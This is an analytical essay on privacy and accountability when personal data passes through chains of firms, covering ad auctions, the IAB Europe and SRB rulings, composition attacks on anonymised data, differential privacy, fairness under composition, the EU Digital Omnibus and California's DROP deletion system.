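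Only the winning bidder shows the porter an ad, but the losing bidders have received the data too. An exchange's contract may forbid them to keep it, but the auction doesn't erase their copies, and the exchange can't see inside their computers. In December 2024 the FTC accused a data broker, Mobilewalla, of keeping information from auctions it had lost. The resulting order bars the company from collecting data from advertising auctions for any purpose except taking part in them. The FTC could therefore act against a losing bidder once it knew which one to pursue, but its order binds only Mobilewalla.

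No official could review a bid request in a tenth of a second, so a regulator can set conditions before the auction or examine records afterwards. Either way, it needs a person or organisation to direct its demands to. Belgium's data protection authority chose the organisation that had written the industry's common rules on consent.

### The IAB Europe case

IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising, runs the Transparency and Consent Framework, under which websites record and pass on users' choices in the TC String. Privacy Laws & Business' *Court of Justice rules on IAB Europe's role in real time bidding* explains that data brokers and advertising platforms receive the string so they know what a user has accepted or refused. Together, the string and an accompanying cookie can be linked to the user's IP address.

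Under the GDPR, the main duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. A processor handles data only on a controller's instructions and has fewer duties. Parties who make these decisions together are joint controllers and must agree on who will carry out which duties.

In February 2022 the Belgian authority decided that IAB Europe was a joint controller, sharing responsibility for the TC Strings and for what other companies later did based on them, such as personalised advertising. The authority fined it €250,000 and gave it two months to propose a plan for complying with the law. IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, which referred the main legal questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

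In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the Court of Justice partly accepted the regulator's theory. A TC String is personal data if someone can, by reasonable means, connect it with an identifier such as an IP address and so identify the user. An association that writes binding rules for storing and sharing these strings can be a joint controller, even without access to the data, if it influences the processing for its own purposes and helps determine why and how it happens. But the association is not automatically a joint controller for what websites, apps and other companies later do with the recorded preferences.

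The Market Court applied the judgment in May 2025. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) reports that the court annulled the original decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the infringements and the fine. The court also held that IAB Europe was not a controller for operations that take place entirely within OpenRTB, the technical protocol for the auctions. Freshfields' *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech* (2025) explains that the court used its full powers to replace the annulled decision with its own, so the regulator did not have to start again on the fine.

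The courts assigned responsibility for each operation rather than for the whole chain. According to IAB Europe's *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024), the Court of Justice had already taken this approach in its 2019 *Fashion ID* judgment, where a website operator and a social media company were joint controllers for only a limited part of what happened to visitors' data. IAB Europe is therefore responsible for how the porter's preferences are recorded and passed on. If a losing bidder ignores them, the bidder is responsible, and perhaps so is whoever sent it the data.

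IAB Europe objected that such a broad idea of control would discourage people from developing standards, since every standard-setting body wants its standard to be useful to its industry. IAB Europe has a stake in the question, but its objection is not unreasonable. Under the court's test, however, a body with a useful standard counts as a controller only if it also writes binding rules on how others handle personal data and has real influence over that handling.

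### When the analysis is spread out too

Many firms receive the same data in the advertising auction. Cobbe, Veale and Singh describe chains in which firms also divide the analysis, each running one component as a service for the next. Even a home thermostat may depend on a national weather service, which gets its readings from thermometers that other people own.

The makeup of these chains can change from one use to the next. In one of their examples, a service that detects a face in a video passes the image to a separate recognition service, which may then trigger a third system that raises an alert. If the first service detects no face, the other two systems are not used. The full list of participants may become clear only after the result. This is harder for a regulator than Prabhu's picture of data spread over several points, because the chain may change after an inspector has mapped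 it.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each participant can see. A firm usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but little beyond that. The maker of an AI model may not know that a customer uses it to screen job applicants, and the customer may not know how the maker trained or tested it. When both are true, nobody has enough information to carry out the risk assessment that many laws and proposals require.

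The European categories of controller and processor fit such chains of firms badly. A small business that rents an AI service will probably count as the controller, and the large company that built the service may count as its processor. The law expects the processor to follow the controller's instructions, but in practice the large company writes the contract, runs the system and can change it at will. Courts look at the facts rather than the labels in a contract, but somebody has to bring a case first. It is also unclear how joint controllers should divide their duties when they do not know about each other.

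The same paper criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act for placing duties about training and testing on customers who could not fulfil them. The final act, adopted in 2024, partly addresses this by requiring makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them. This extends information one step along the supply chain, but a firm three steps away may still have none.

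Their argument is mainly conceptual, and they did not count how many firms take part in a typical chain. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and adapt those of others. As developers built on one another's work, licences tended to become more permissive, often in breach of the original terms, and documentation tended to get shorter. Conditions set at the start of a chain therefore appear to weaken along it. The study covers published models, whose parents anyone can look up. In a chain of private services, the contracts and data flows are usually confidential, so outsiders can measure much less.

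Cobbe and colleagues also report that many chains have come to depend on the same few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Regulators could apply rules to these companies, but a shared supplier doesn't necessarily know what its customers are doing. They suggest that AI providers could check their customers' identities and purposes, as banks must, but this would reveal only one or two further steps in the chain.

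### Making all of them answer

The law can respond by making firms jointly responsible, however many there are. Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work, notes in its discussion of Cobbe and colleagues' paper that most proposed rules for algorithms assume somebody can control the system. It adds that the problem of many hands has already led some people to argue for strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm even if it was not at fault. The GDPR contains a milder rule. When several controllers or processors are involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the firm that pays can recover a share from the others.

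The IAB Europe case supports this reply up to a point. The courts held the association responsible even though it had none of the data its members processed. Because the association wrote the rules, the proceeding against it also changed the terms for many websites and bidders at once, which no other single proceeding could easily have done. IAB Europe says version 2.2 of the framework included changes meant to address regulators' concerns, for example about companies that personalised advertising without relying on consent. Some of those changes came from the plan it had submitted to the Belgian authority.

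The complaints date from 2019, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, but the €250,000 fine became secure only in May 2025. By then the industry had already replaced version 2.0 of the framework, which the ruling concerned. The Belgian authority had approved the association's compliance plan in January 2023, but IAB Europe (2026) announced in January 2026 that the Market Court had annulled that approval too. Several measures in the plan were based on the assumption that the association was responsible for what happened after the TC String had been passed on. Nearly seven years after the complaints, the regulator had to decide again what the association must change.

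Not all of this delay came from the number of firms. The Market Court found that the authority had not investigated or explained its first decision well enough, and that it had approved the plan without hearing IAB Europe. Mistakes like these could have held up a case against a single company. The reference to the Court of Justice took another eighteen months, but the ruling settled a new question of law, so the next case against a standard-setting body should be considerably faster.

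The annulment of the compliance plan is different, because it follows from how the law divides a chain into operations. A regulator can't order IAB Europe to fix what the bidders do. It would have to pursue the bidders and exchanges, each of which remains responsible for its own processing. The law would support those cases, but there are a great many possible defendants, and the regulator would first have to find out what data each had kept. The rule on full compensation is limited in the same way, since it covers only firms involved in the same processing. In Lyon, the porter might have a claim against the analytics firm for the faulty score and another against the weather company for selling the readings, but neither firm would automatically be liable for the insurer's price.

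Engineers have suggested attaching the rules to the data instead. D'Acquisto, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues warned in *Privacy by design in big data* (2015), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, that when several controllers share data, one may not respect another's privacy requirements. They recommended research into automated enforcement, including by cryptography, so that no recipient could refuse to comply. The TC String achieves only part of this. It carries the porter's choices to every bidder in machine-readable form, but a bidder can still ignore them.

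The porter could also try to trace the data personally. European law gives people a right to learn who has received their data, and Cobbe and colleagues note that the Court of Justice has read this as a right to the recipients' names. If a company doesn't know the names, it may give categories instead, such as "advertising partners". The porter then wouldn't know where to send the next request.

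## Why parts that each pass a check can fail together

In the IAB Europe case, the courts held each organisation responsible for its own operations. This is enough to protect people only if operations that are acceptable separately remain acceptable when combined. Computer scientists use the term "composition" for combining several data releases or several decision systems. They have proved that, for some well-known checks, every part can pass while the whole fails.

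### Two hospitals and one patient

Hospitals publish discharge records so that researchers can study disease. Deleting the names doesn't hide the patients, because a postcode, a sex and a date of birth often fit only one person, and a voter list can supply that person's name. In the late 1990s Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed a stricter rule, k-anonymity. It applies to the quasi-identifier, a set of ordinary facts that an outsider could link with other data to identify at least one person. A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 others. A hospital can achieve this by making the facts coarser, for example by shortening the postcode 13012 to 130** and replacing the age 28 with "under 30". The hospital leaves the diagnoses exact because researchers need them.

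Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, showed how an outsider can defeat such tables by comparing them. In a simplified version of their example, two hospitals in the same city each publish a 4-anonymous table. A 28-year-old woman from postcode 13012 has visited both for the same illness, and her employer knows this. Her age and postcode match four records at each hospital.

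| Hospital A: postcode 130**, under 30 | Hospital B: postcode 130**, under 35 |
| --- | --- |
| Asthma | Tuberculosis |
| Diabetes | HIV |
| HIV | Cancer |
| Heart disease | Flu |

Only HIV appears in both groups, so it must be her diagnosis. With either table alone, the employer would have had only a one-in-four chance of guessing it.

Both hospitals followed the rule, and even a stricter reviewer at hospital A could not have seen the problem. If hospital B's four patients had had the same diagnoses as hospital A's, the employer would have learned nothing from comparing the tables. The safety of hospital A's table therefore depends on what hospital B publishes, which no reviewer can learn by inspecting hospital A's table. This illustrates the second premise in Prabhu's argument, that reviewers at a checkpoint can judge only what is visible there.

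The attack works only if the employer knows that she visited both hospitals, and only if she went to both with the same complaint. If she had visited hospital B with a broken wrist, the employer might have found no diagnosis in common, or the wrong one.

To measure how often the attack works, Ganta and colleagues used two sets of census records, with occupation in place of a diagnosis. From each set they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common. They made each sample k-anonymous separately, with k = 5, and compared the two.

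| | Adult database | IPUMS database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the database | 30,162 | 70,187 |
| Possible occupations | 14 | 247 |
| Exact occupation revealed | about 12% | about 60% |
| Narrowed to four occupations or fewer | over 60% | about 95% |

A larger k protected more people, as did two stricter rules. The first requires a good mix of occupations in every group, and the second requires each group's mix to resemble that of the whole table. Data released under either rule still leaked a good deal of information and was much coarser. In the IPUMS records with k = 10, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 under one setting of the first rule and to about 1,300 under one setting of the second.

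These percentages probably overstate the attacker's success, because the researchers assumed that he always finds the right group. For one method of forming groups, they tested a simple way of finding a person's group and found that it worked about 70% of the time. They also pointed out that these rules were not designed for independent releases. But a hospital can't coordinate its releases with others if it doesn't know who else is publishing.

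### A guarantee that adds up

Differential privacy, the noise-adding technique in which Prabhu placed some hope, does survive composition. Take any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ only in one person's record. A procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can affect the chance of any result. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so changing a person's diagnosis in the database can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

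Differential privacy guarantees only that an outsider will draw the same conclusions whether or not a person's own record is included. Ganta and colleagues describe it this way, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry. Target could still have used a differentially private analysis to learn which shopping habits are typical of pregnancy, and then applied that knowledge to a customer who had told it nothing.

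Suppose ten organisations hold her record and each publishes a result with its own independent noise. The chance of any particular combination of ten results is the product of ten separate chances. Changing her record can multiply each of those by at most e^ε, so it can multiply the product by at most e^(10ε). In general, n releases at ε each have a combined privacy loss of up to nε. For ten releases at ε = 0.5, the combined loss is up to 5, and the limit on the ratio rises from about 1.65 for one release to about 148 for all ten.

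If her employer had thought there was a 1% chance that she had HIV, her record in one release could raise that to at most 1.6%, and in ten releases to at most about 60%. These are worst cases, and a typical employer would learn far less. Mathematicians have found tighter formulas, but these help mainly when there are many releases with a very small ε each, and they allow a tiny chance that the guarantee fails.

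Unlike k-anonymity, this guarantee weakens at a known rate with each release, even if the ten organisations don't know about one another. Each can design its release alone, but to keep the total privacy loss low, someone has to add up the losses from all ten releases and refuse an eleventh.

### Who could keep the account

An organisation that holds all the data can limit the total privacy loss from its own releases. It sets a limit, often called a privacy budget, subtracts the privacy loss from each release, and stops releasing data when the budget is used up.

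The US Census Bureau adopted this approach for the 2020 census after an experiment on its 2010 tables, which contained billions of statistics, all published under its confidentiality rules. Its researchers treated the statistics as a set of equations and solved for the age, sex, race and ethnicity of the people on each block. By matching the answers to commercial data, they correctly named about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that many of the matches would have occurred by chance, because a guess at the ages and sexes on a block is often right for someone who lives there.

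The Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for the tables used to draw voting districts in 2020. The corresponding limit on the ratio is about 330 million, which guarantees almost nothing in the worst case. The noise probably protects people much better than that, but the Bureau's proof doesn't show how much better. Local governments were already complaining that the counts for small places were inaccurate, and a lower ε would have made them less accurate.

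A company can also choose a generous privacy budget. In 2017 outside researchers examined Apple's system for collecting usage statistics from Mac computers and calculated that it allowed a privacy loss of up to 16 before the budget reset each day. Apple disputed their analysis. A single data holder can enforce a limit on total privacy loss, but someone else may need to set that limit.

It is much harder to see who could keep the account for unconnected firms. The patient can't, because she doesn't know which brokers have her records. A regulator could require every organisation to register its releases, but to work out each person's total it would also need to know who is in which database, and a register of that would itself reveal which hospitals people had visited. The regulator could instead assume that everyone is in every database, but then the budget would run out almost immediately.

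The account would also have to leave out most of the data that firms now exchange. A k-anonymous table contains exact diagnoses and no noise, so no finite ε describes it, and the same is true of the merged file that the broker sells in the porter's story. A shared budget seems realistic for a group of hospitals or statistics offices that agree to one, but it is not realistic for a market in which a buyer wants the raw records.

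### Fair decisions that combine unfairly

Whether a decision system treats people fairly can also depend on other systems. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied a standard called individual fairness. It needs a measure, for each task, of how much any two people differ in ways that matter to that task. A system is individually fair if any two people's chances of a good outcome differ by no more than this measure. If the task is showing a job advertisement, for example, two equally qualified people must have the same chance of seeing it.

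Suppose Maya and Ines are equally qualified, and Maya has just had a baby. An employer bids 80% of the time to show each of them its job advertisement, which is fair. A seller of household goods bids 75% of the time for Maya and 25% of the time for Ines, which is also fair by the standard for its own task, since new parents buy more household goods. The page has one advertising space, and the seller outbids the employer whenever both bid. Each woman therefore sees the job advertisement only when the employer bids and the seller does not.

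| | Maya | Ines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employer bids | 80% | 80% |
| Seller bids | 75% | 25% |
| Sees the job advertisement | 25% × 80% = 20% | 75% × 80% = 60% |

Someone who tested the employer's bidding and the seller's bidding separately would find nothing wrong with either. Dwork and Ilvento proved more generally that for any two tasks on which people differ, there are systems that are fair alone but unfair once they compete for the same people, whatever rule the platform uses to choose between them. The theorem doesn't show that every pair of systems behaves this way, but Dwork and Ilvento expect the problem to be common. They cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker in which demand for some groups' attention skewed the delivery of an advertisement intended to be gender-neutral.

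The employer might notice that too few women see its advertisement and decide to bid more to reach them. The seller still outbids it for new mothers, so the extra advertisements go to other women. Equal numbers of men and women may then see the advertisement, while mothers see hardly any job advertisements. The employer may be unable to discover this because the law may forbid it from collecting data on who has children.

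Dwork and Ilvento also found a remedy, which the platform can apply without changing either bidding system. It first picks one of the two advertisers at random, with the same odds for every user, and only then asks whether that advertiser wants to bid. With even odds, Maya and Ines would each see the job advertisement 40% of the time. But the space would be empty more often. Maya would see some advertisement 77.5% of the time instead of 95%, and the platform would lose the income from the difference. The platform could therefore apply the remedy by itself but has a reason not to, and neither advertiser can apply it alone.

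Systems that perform the same task can also be unfair in combination, even when they don't compete. For example, two colleges might each give one applicant a 20% chance of admission and a slightly weaker applicant a 10% chance. If a gap of ten percentage points is fair, each college is fair on its own. But if the colleges decide independently, the stronger applicant has a 36% chance of getting into at least one and the weaker applicant has a 19% chance, so the gap grows to 17 points. The gap would shrink again if both applicants applied to enough colleges.

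Parts that look unfair alone can also form a fair system, so a failed test of one part doesn't prove that the whole is unfair. Fairness has no general equivalent of the rule that privacy losses add up. To calculate how unfair the whole might be, an auditor needs to know how the parts interact as well as how unfair each one is.

### Anonymity as a legal threshold

European data protection law depends heavily on one such check, which is whether data is anonymous. The GDPR covers information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. Once a company has made its data anonymous, it no longer has to respect purpose limitation, answer requests from the people concerned or delete anything. A person is identifiable if somebody could pick them out by means "reasonably likely to be used". The EU's Court of Justice has held that a means doesn't count if the risk of identification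 is insignificant in practice, for instance because identifying the person is illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

Several experiments have made data holders less confident about passing this test. In the 1990s Sweeney found the hospital records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in data the state had released without names, by comparing his date of birth, sex and postcode with a voter list. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew eight of a Netflix subscriber's film ratings could single out the right record among about 500,000 subscribers 99% of the time, even with two of the ratings wrong and the dates up to two weeks off. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million mobile phone users, and the porter's weather app records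 hundreds of locations a day.

Experts disagree about how dangerous this is. An attacker who singles out a record still needs a second source that contains the person's name. Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, argued that Weld was a special case. Newspapers had reported his collapse and hospital stay, and the voter list omitted so many residents that the match alone could not have proved the record was his. Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 published attacks in 2011 and found that only two had targeted data de-identified according to existing standards. Only one of those two involved health records, and it identified about one person in 7,500.

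Narayanan and Edward Felten replied in 2014 that success rates from past demonstrations are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do, and that nobody had found an effective way to make detailed location histories anonymous. The two sides are mostly talking about different data. A hospital table with a few coarse columns can be quite safe if little else is public about the patients. A long record of where someone goes or what they watch is much easier to match to a person, and big data mostly consists of such records.

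Language models have reduced the work of re-identifying people, at least from text. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested tools that remove names and other obvious identifiers. A commercial tool from Microsoft failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical texts, because an attacker could use the remaining details to find the right record. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, describes a system that uses language models to extract clues from an anonymous account's posts, search for people who fit and compare the best candidates. In the most favourable test, it found 68% of the correct matches and nine in ten of its answers were right, while the best older method found almost no matches.

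The researchers needed accounts with known owners to check their results, and for one test they used people who had linked their own profiles. Such people may be less careful than someone with a reason to hide. But the legal test considers the time, money and labour needed to identify someone, and all three are falling. A file that was anonymous when a company released it could therefore become personal data a few years later, even if nobody changes it.

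### EDPS v SRB

In a case about a failed bank, the Court of Justice considered how the test applies to data that pass between organisations. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte after replacing each name with a code, which is called pseudonymisation. The SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data, and some of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions.

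The EDPS decided that Deloitte had received personal data and that the SRB should have told people about it. The EU's General Court annulled this decision in 2023. On appeal, the EDPS (2025) relied on wording in the law that counts means of identifying people that could be used by the data holder "or by another person". On that view, the comments would stay personal data in Deloitte's hands as long as the SRB could identify who wrote them.

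In September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back, but it didn't fully agree with either side. According to the press release on the ruling, CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the codes really prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. The SRB still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected their comments, and it knew then who they were.

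Deloitte's lack of the key does not settle whether it holds personal data. As Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains, the codes must also prevent Deloitte from identifying the commenters by cross-checking their comments with other information. The court thus took into account that datasets can be combined. A regulator who wants to know whether a file is personal data must now find out what else its holder has or could easily get, and the file's status may change whenever the holder buys another one.

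In *When data relate to us*, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reads the ruling as confirming that pseudonymised data are still personal data because re-identification is possible. That is hard to reconcile with the court's own summary. EDRi has better support for its claim that the court kept a broad view of which data relate to a person, since the judges held that an opinion is always closely linked to whoever expressed it.

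### The Digital Omnibus

Two months after the ruling, the European Commission proposed adding a version of it to the GDPR. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that the Commission expects to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the proposed rule as meaning that information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person it is about.

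Rijo says that this would codify the ruling. The EU's data protection authorities saw it as a bigger change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the head of the EDPS as saying that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". In a joint opinion, the EDPS and the board of national regulators objected that the new text defined personal data by what they are not. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the two bodies also opposed letting the Commission decide, through later technical rules, when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

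The most important case for a data chain is when a firm that can't identify anyone passes data to a firm that can. Under the Commission's text, the data would become personal only for the firm that can identify people. Under a June 2026 draft from the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, the data would be personal for both firms, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

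Suppose that in Lyon the broker replaces the porter's name with a code before selling the merged file. The analytics firm mistakes the bus for a car, attaches a bad score to the code and sends both to the insurer, which has the key. If the analytics firm can't identify the porter, the Commission's text would leave it outside the GDPR, so the porter could not use that law to make the firm correct the score, even though the firm made the mistake. Under the Council's draft, the firm would be handling personal data at least when it sent the score to the insurer. In practice, a detailed location history would probably let the firm work out who the porter was, so it might have duties under either text.

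Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, warns that the Commission's new definition would make large amounts of advertising data formally non-personal, while hostile buyers further along the broker chain could still exploit them. The Swedish business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, objects instead to the Council's retreat from that definition, which its *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* calls a step in entirely the wrong direction. In comments collected in March for the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Austria welcomed keeping the existing definition, while Sweden wanted to continue discussing a new one.

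The Council's position, agreed on 21 October 2026, keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data but adds an article on pseudonymisation. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the person. If that party passed the data to someone who could, it would be processing personal data again. A firm that handles data on another's behalf would always remain under the GDPR. Cornelißen thinks this article brings back part of the Commission's idea, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes the definition as unchanged only on the surface. They are right that some recipients would fall outside the law, but the Court of Justice had already allowed for that in the SRB case. The rule on passing data along is the larger difference from the Commission's text, and would make it harder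 for a firm to avoid responsibility by not knowing names.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Rudl reports that Germany had wanted a study of the likely effects first, and the Commission has not carried out a full one. The European Trade Union Institute has since published its own study of the package. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, dated 17 November, Turki (2026) reports that the institute concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

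The European Parliament still has to agree its position before negotiations can start, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members have proposed to the parts of the package on data protection and online privacy.

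## Deleting data that have been copied or used to train models

The hospital porter may find out about the driving score only when the premium goes up. By then it is too late to refuse consent, but the porter can still demand that companies delete the data. Deletion comes at the end of the data chain, after the harmful use has happened, so unlike earlier checks it does not require anyone to predict that use. But someone has to know who holds copies, be able to make every holder delete them, and undo anything derived from the data, such as a score or a trained model.

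### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the European Union's GDPR gives people a right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten. A company must erase someone's personal data on request if, for example, it no longer needs them for the original purpose, it processed them unlawfully, or the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for processing them. It can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data to defend a legal claim.

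The right to erasure partly covers copies held by others. A company that has passed data on must tell each recipient about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the company made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to tell others who use them that the person wants links and copies removed. If the porter lived in Lyon and asked the weather company to erase the data, the company should therefore tell the data broker. The broker could still keep its copy if it had its own legal ground, and the porter might never learn whether the broker had been told.

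### One request to hundreds of brokers

California has tried to solve the first two problems, finding the holders and reaching them, with a public registry and a single request. Under its Delete Act of 2023, data brokers must register every January with the California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, and disclose, for example, whether they collect precise locations or have sold data to police or AI developers. They also pay an annual fee, which will rise from $6,000 to $9,500 for 2027, according to WSGR's *CalPrivacy Authorizes Rulemaking on Opt-Out Signals, Raises Data Broker Fees* (2026).

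The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened to the public on 1 January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. The cycle, which CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* describes for brokers, works like this:

1. A person proves that they live in California and enters details such as a name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number. They can add the advertising identifier of a phone, the identifier of a connected television or the identification number of a car.
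2. DROP converts the details into hashes, which are scrambled codes that always come out the same for the same input. It sorts them into six lists, one for each kind of identifier.
3. At least once every 45 days, each broker downloads the lists that correspond to the kinds of data it holds.
4. The broker puts its own records into the same format, hashes them in the same way and looks for identical codes.
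5. When it finds a match, it deletes the person's data, including inferences, and tells its contractors to do the same. If several people share the identifier, as a family might share a phone number, the broker may keep their data but must stop selling them.
6. The broker reports to DROP what it did with each request.
7. It keeps a list of everyone who asked, and checks newly acquired records against that list before selling them.

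The last step extends DROP to data the broker receives after the porter's request. The weather company may go on selling data on the porter's movements every day, but the broker has to screen each new batch without the porter asking again.

Hashing is supposed to stop brokers from learning about people they don't already have on file. It protects phone numbers only weakly, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and a computer can try them all. The main protection for those numbers is the rule that brokers may use the lists only to comply with the Delete Act.

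### The first results

California had 581 registered data brokers in June 2026, a record at the time (CalPrivacy, *Privacy Momentum Builds*, 2026), and more than 650 by October. The number of people using DROP has grown faster, from more than 325,000 in July (CalPrivacy, *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?*, 2026) to more than 475,000 in mid-August (Governor Newsom's office, *ICYMI*, 2026) and more than 600,000 by late November, or about 1.5% of California's population.

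The first figures on deletion came in October. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), 99% of users had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% had data deleted by 100 or more. The agency described these as results for the first three months, although brokers had been processing requests for only about two. In November it reported an average of more than 200 deletions per user.

Those numbers are based on what brokers told the agency they had done, as Tobin (2026) points out in *The Fine Print*, written for the blog of a company that makes a privacy app. The agency also hasn't explained how it counts a deletion. Brokers report on each identifier separately, so a broker that matched both an email address and a phone number might add two deletions to a person's total.

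"Deleted" can also mean less than it appears to. Under the draft rules in CalPrivacy's *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026), a broker reports a record as deleted if it has erased any of the data, even when it lawfully keeps the rest. It may leave backups unchanged until someone restores or uses them, and it may de-identify data instead of erasing them. A broker could remove the porter's name from a file of journeys, decide that the file no longer identifies anyone, and report a deletion. This might do little for the porter, since detailed location histories are often easy to match to a person again.

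The brokers' reports may be unreliable. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, checked the privacy policies of all 522 brokers registered in 2025. Brokers had to publish how many requests they had received under each of five privacy rights, but only 9% published everything required. The researchers later compared the published figures with those the brokers had given the registry for the same year. Of the 457 brokers they could match across the two sources, only 27 had identical numbers in both.

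They also tested how a sample of 250 brokers handled requests, and estimated that 43% of all registered brokers made it impossible to exercise every right. One broker's form required eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row. The tests took place before DROP began, which removes this obstacle because people no longer use the brokers' own forms. The mismatched numbers are more worrying, since DROP still relies on brokers to report accurately. Some of the mismatches may be honest mistakes, because the reporting rules were confusing and the law set no fine for failing to publish the figures.

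In September 2026, CalPrivacy's enforcement division warned that it had also seen brokers give incorrect information when they registered. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) sets out a penalty of $200 for each day the wrong information stays in the registry, whether the broker lied or made a mistake. The agency did not say how many brokers were involved. A false entry wouldn't stop a DROP request from reaching the broker, but it could hide that the broker sells location data to the police.

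The Delete Act requires an independent audit of each broker every three years, starting in January 2028. CalPrivacy began formal rulemaking for the audits on 13 November 2026 and planned a public hearing for 6 January 2027, according to its *Data Broker Updates and Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Audit Regulations* (2026). Under the August draft of the rules, the first audit reports would be due by November 2028 and cover the two years from August 2026. An auditor might therefore not examine one of the first deletions until more than two years after the broker reported it.

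Until then the agency relies mostly on the threat of fines. A broker that fails to delete owes $200 per request per day, so one that ignored 600,000 requests for one day could in theory owe $120 million. The fines so far have been far smaller, and most were for not registering. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* lists several between about $35,000 and $57,000. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia broker agreed in September 2026 to pay $36,400 for registering late. That equals $200 a day for 182 days.

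### Who a central request can reach

DROP is good evidence that a regulator can reach data spread across many firms. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that the median broker, among those that published figures, received 3,268 requests of all kinds in 2024. A few received far more. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* reports that the location company Cuebiq processed 26 million deletion requests that year. Now every registered broker has to handle requests from hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom had probably never heard of the company. California achieved this without shrinking the industry to a few firms, by making all the brokers use a single platform.

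But the request doesn't bind firms that deal with the person directly, and it covers only some of the data that brokers hold. If the porter lived in California and used DROP, the result would probably look like this:

| Firm | What it holds | Effect of the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weather company | Location readings from its own app | None, because the porter is its user |
| Data broker | The merged file | It must delete the file if it finds a match, except for exempt data such as public records |
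| Analytics firm | The driving score | Probably none if federal credit reporting law covers the score |
| Insurer | The score and the premium | None, because the porter is its customer |

The broker might also find no match if it files the location readings under the phone's advertising identifier and the porter gives DROP only a name and an email address. It could then truthfully report that it found no record.

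The Delete Act also doesn't make the broker recall data it has already sold. The broker must pass the request to its contractors, but the rules don't require it to contact its customers. A customer that is itself a registered broker will get the request through DROP, but an insurer won't.

A new amendment to the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, narrows this gap. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that the Act has required a business to delete only data it collected from the person who asks, not data it bought from others. The amendment, which Governor Newsom signed on 27 September 2026, removes this exception from 1 January 2027. The porter could then ask the insurer to delete the score it bought, although the insurer might rely on other exceptions, for instance if it needs the score for the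 policy. The amendment doesn't extend DROP, so the porter would have to know about the insurer's purchase and write to the insurer separately.

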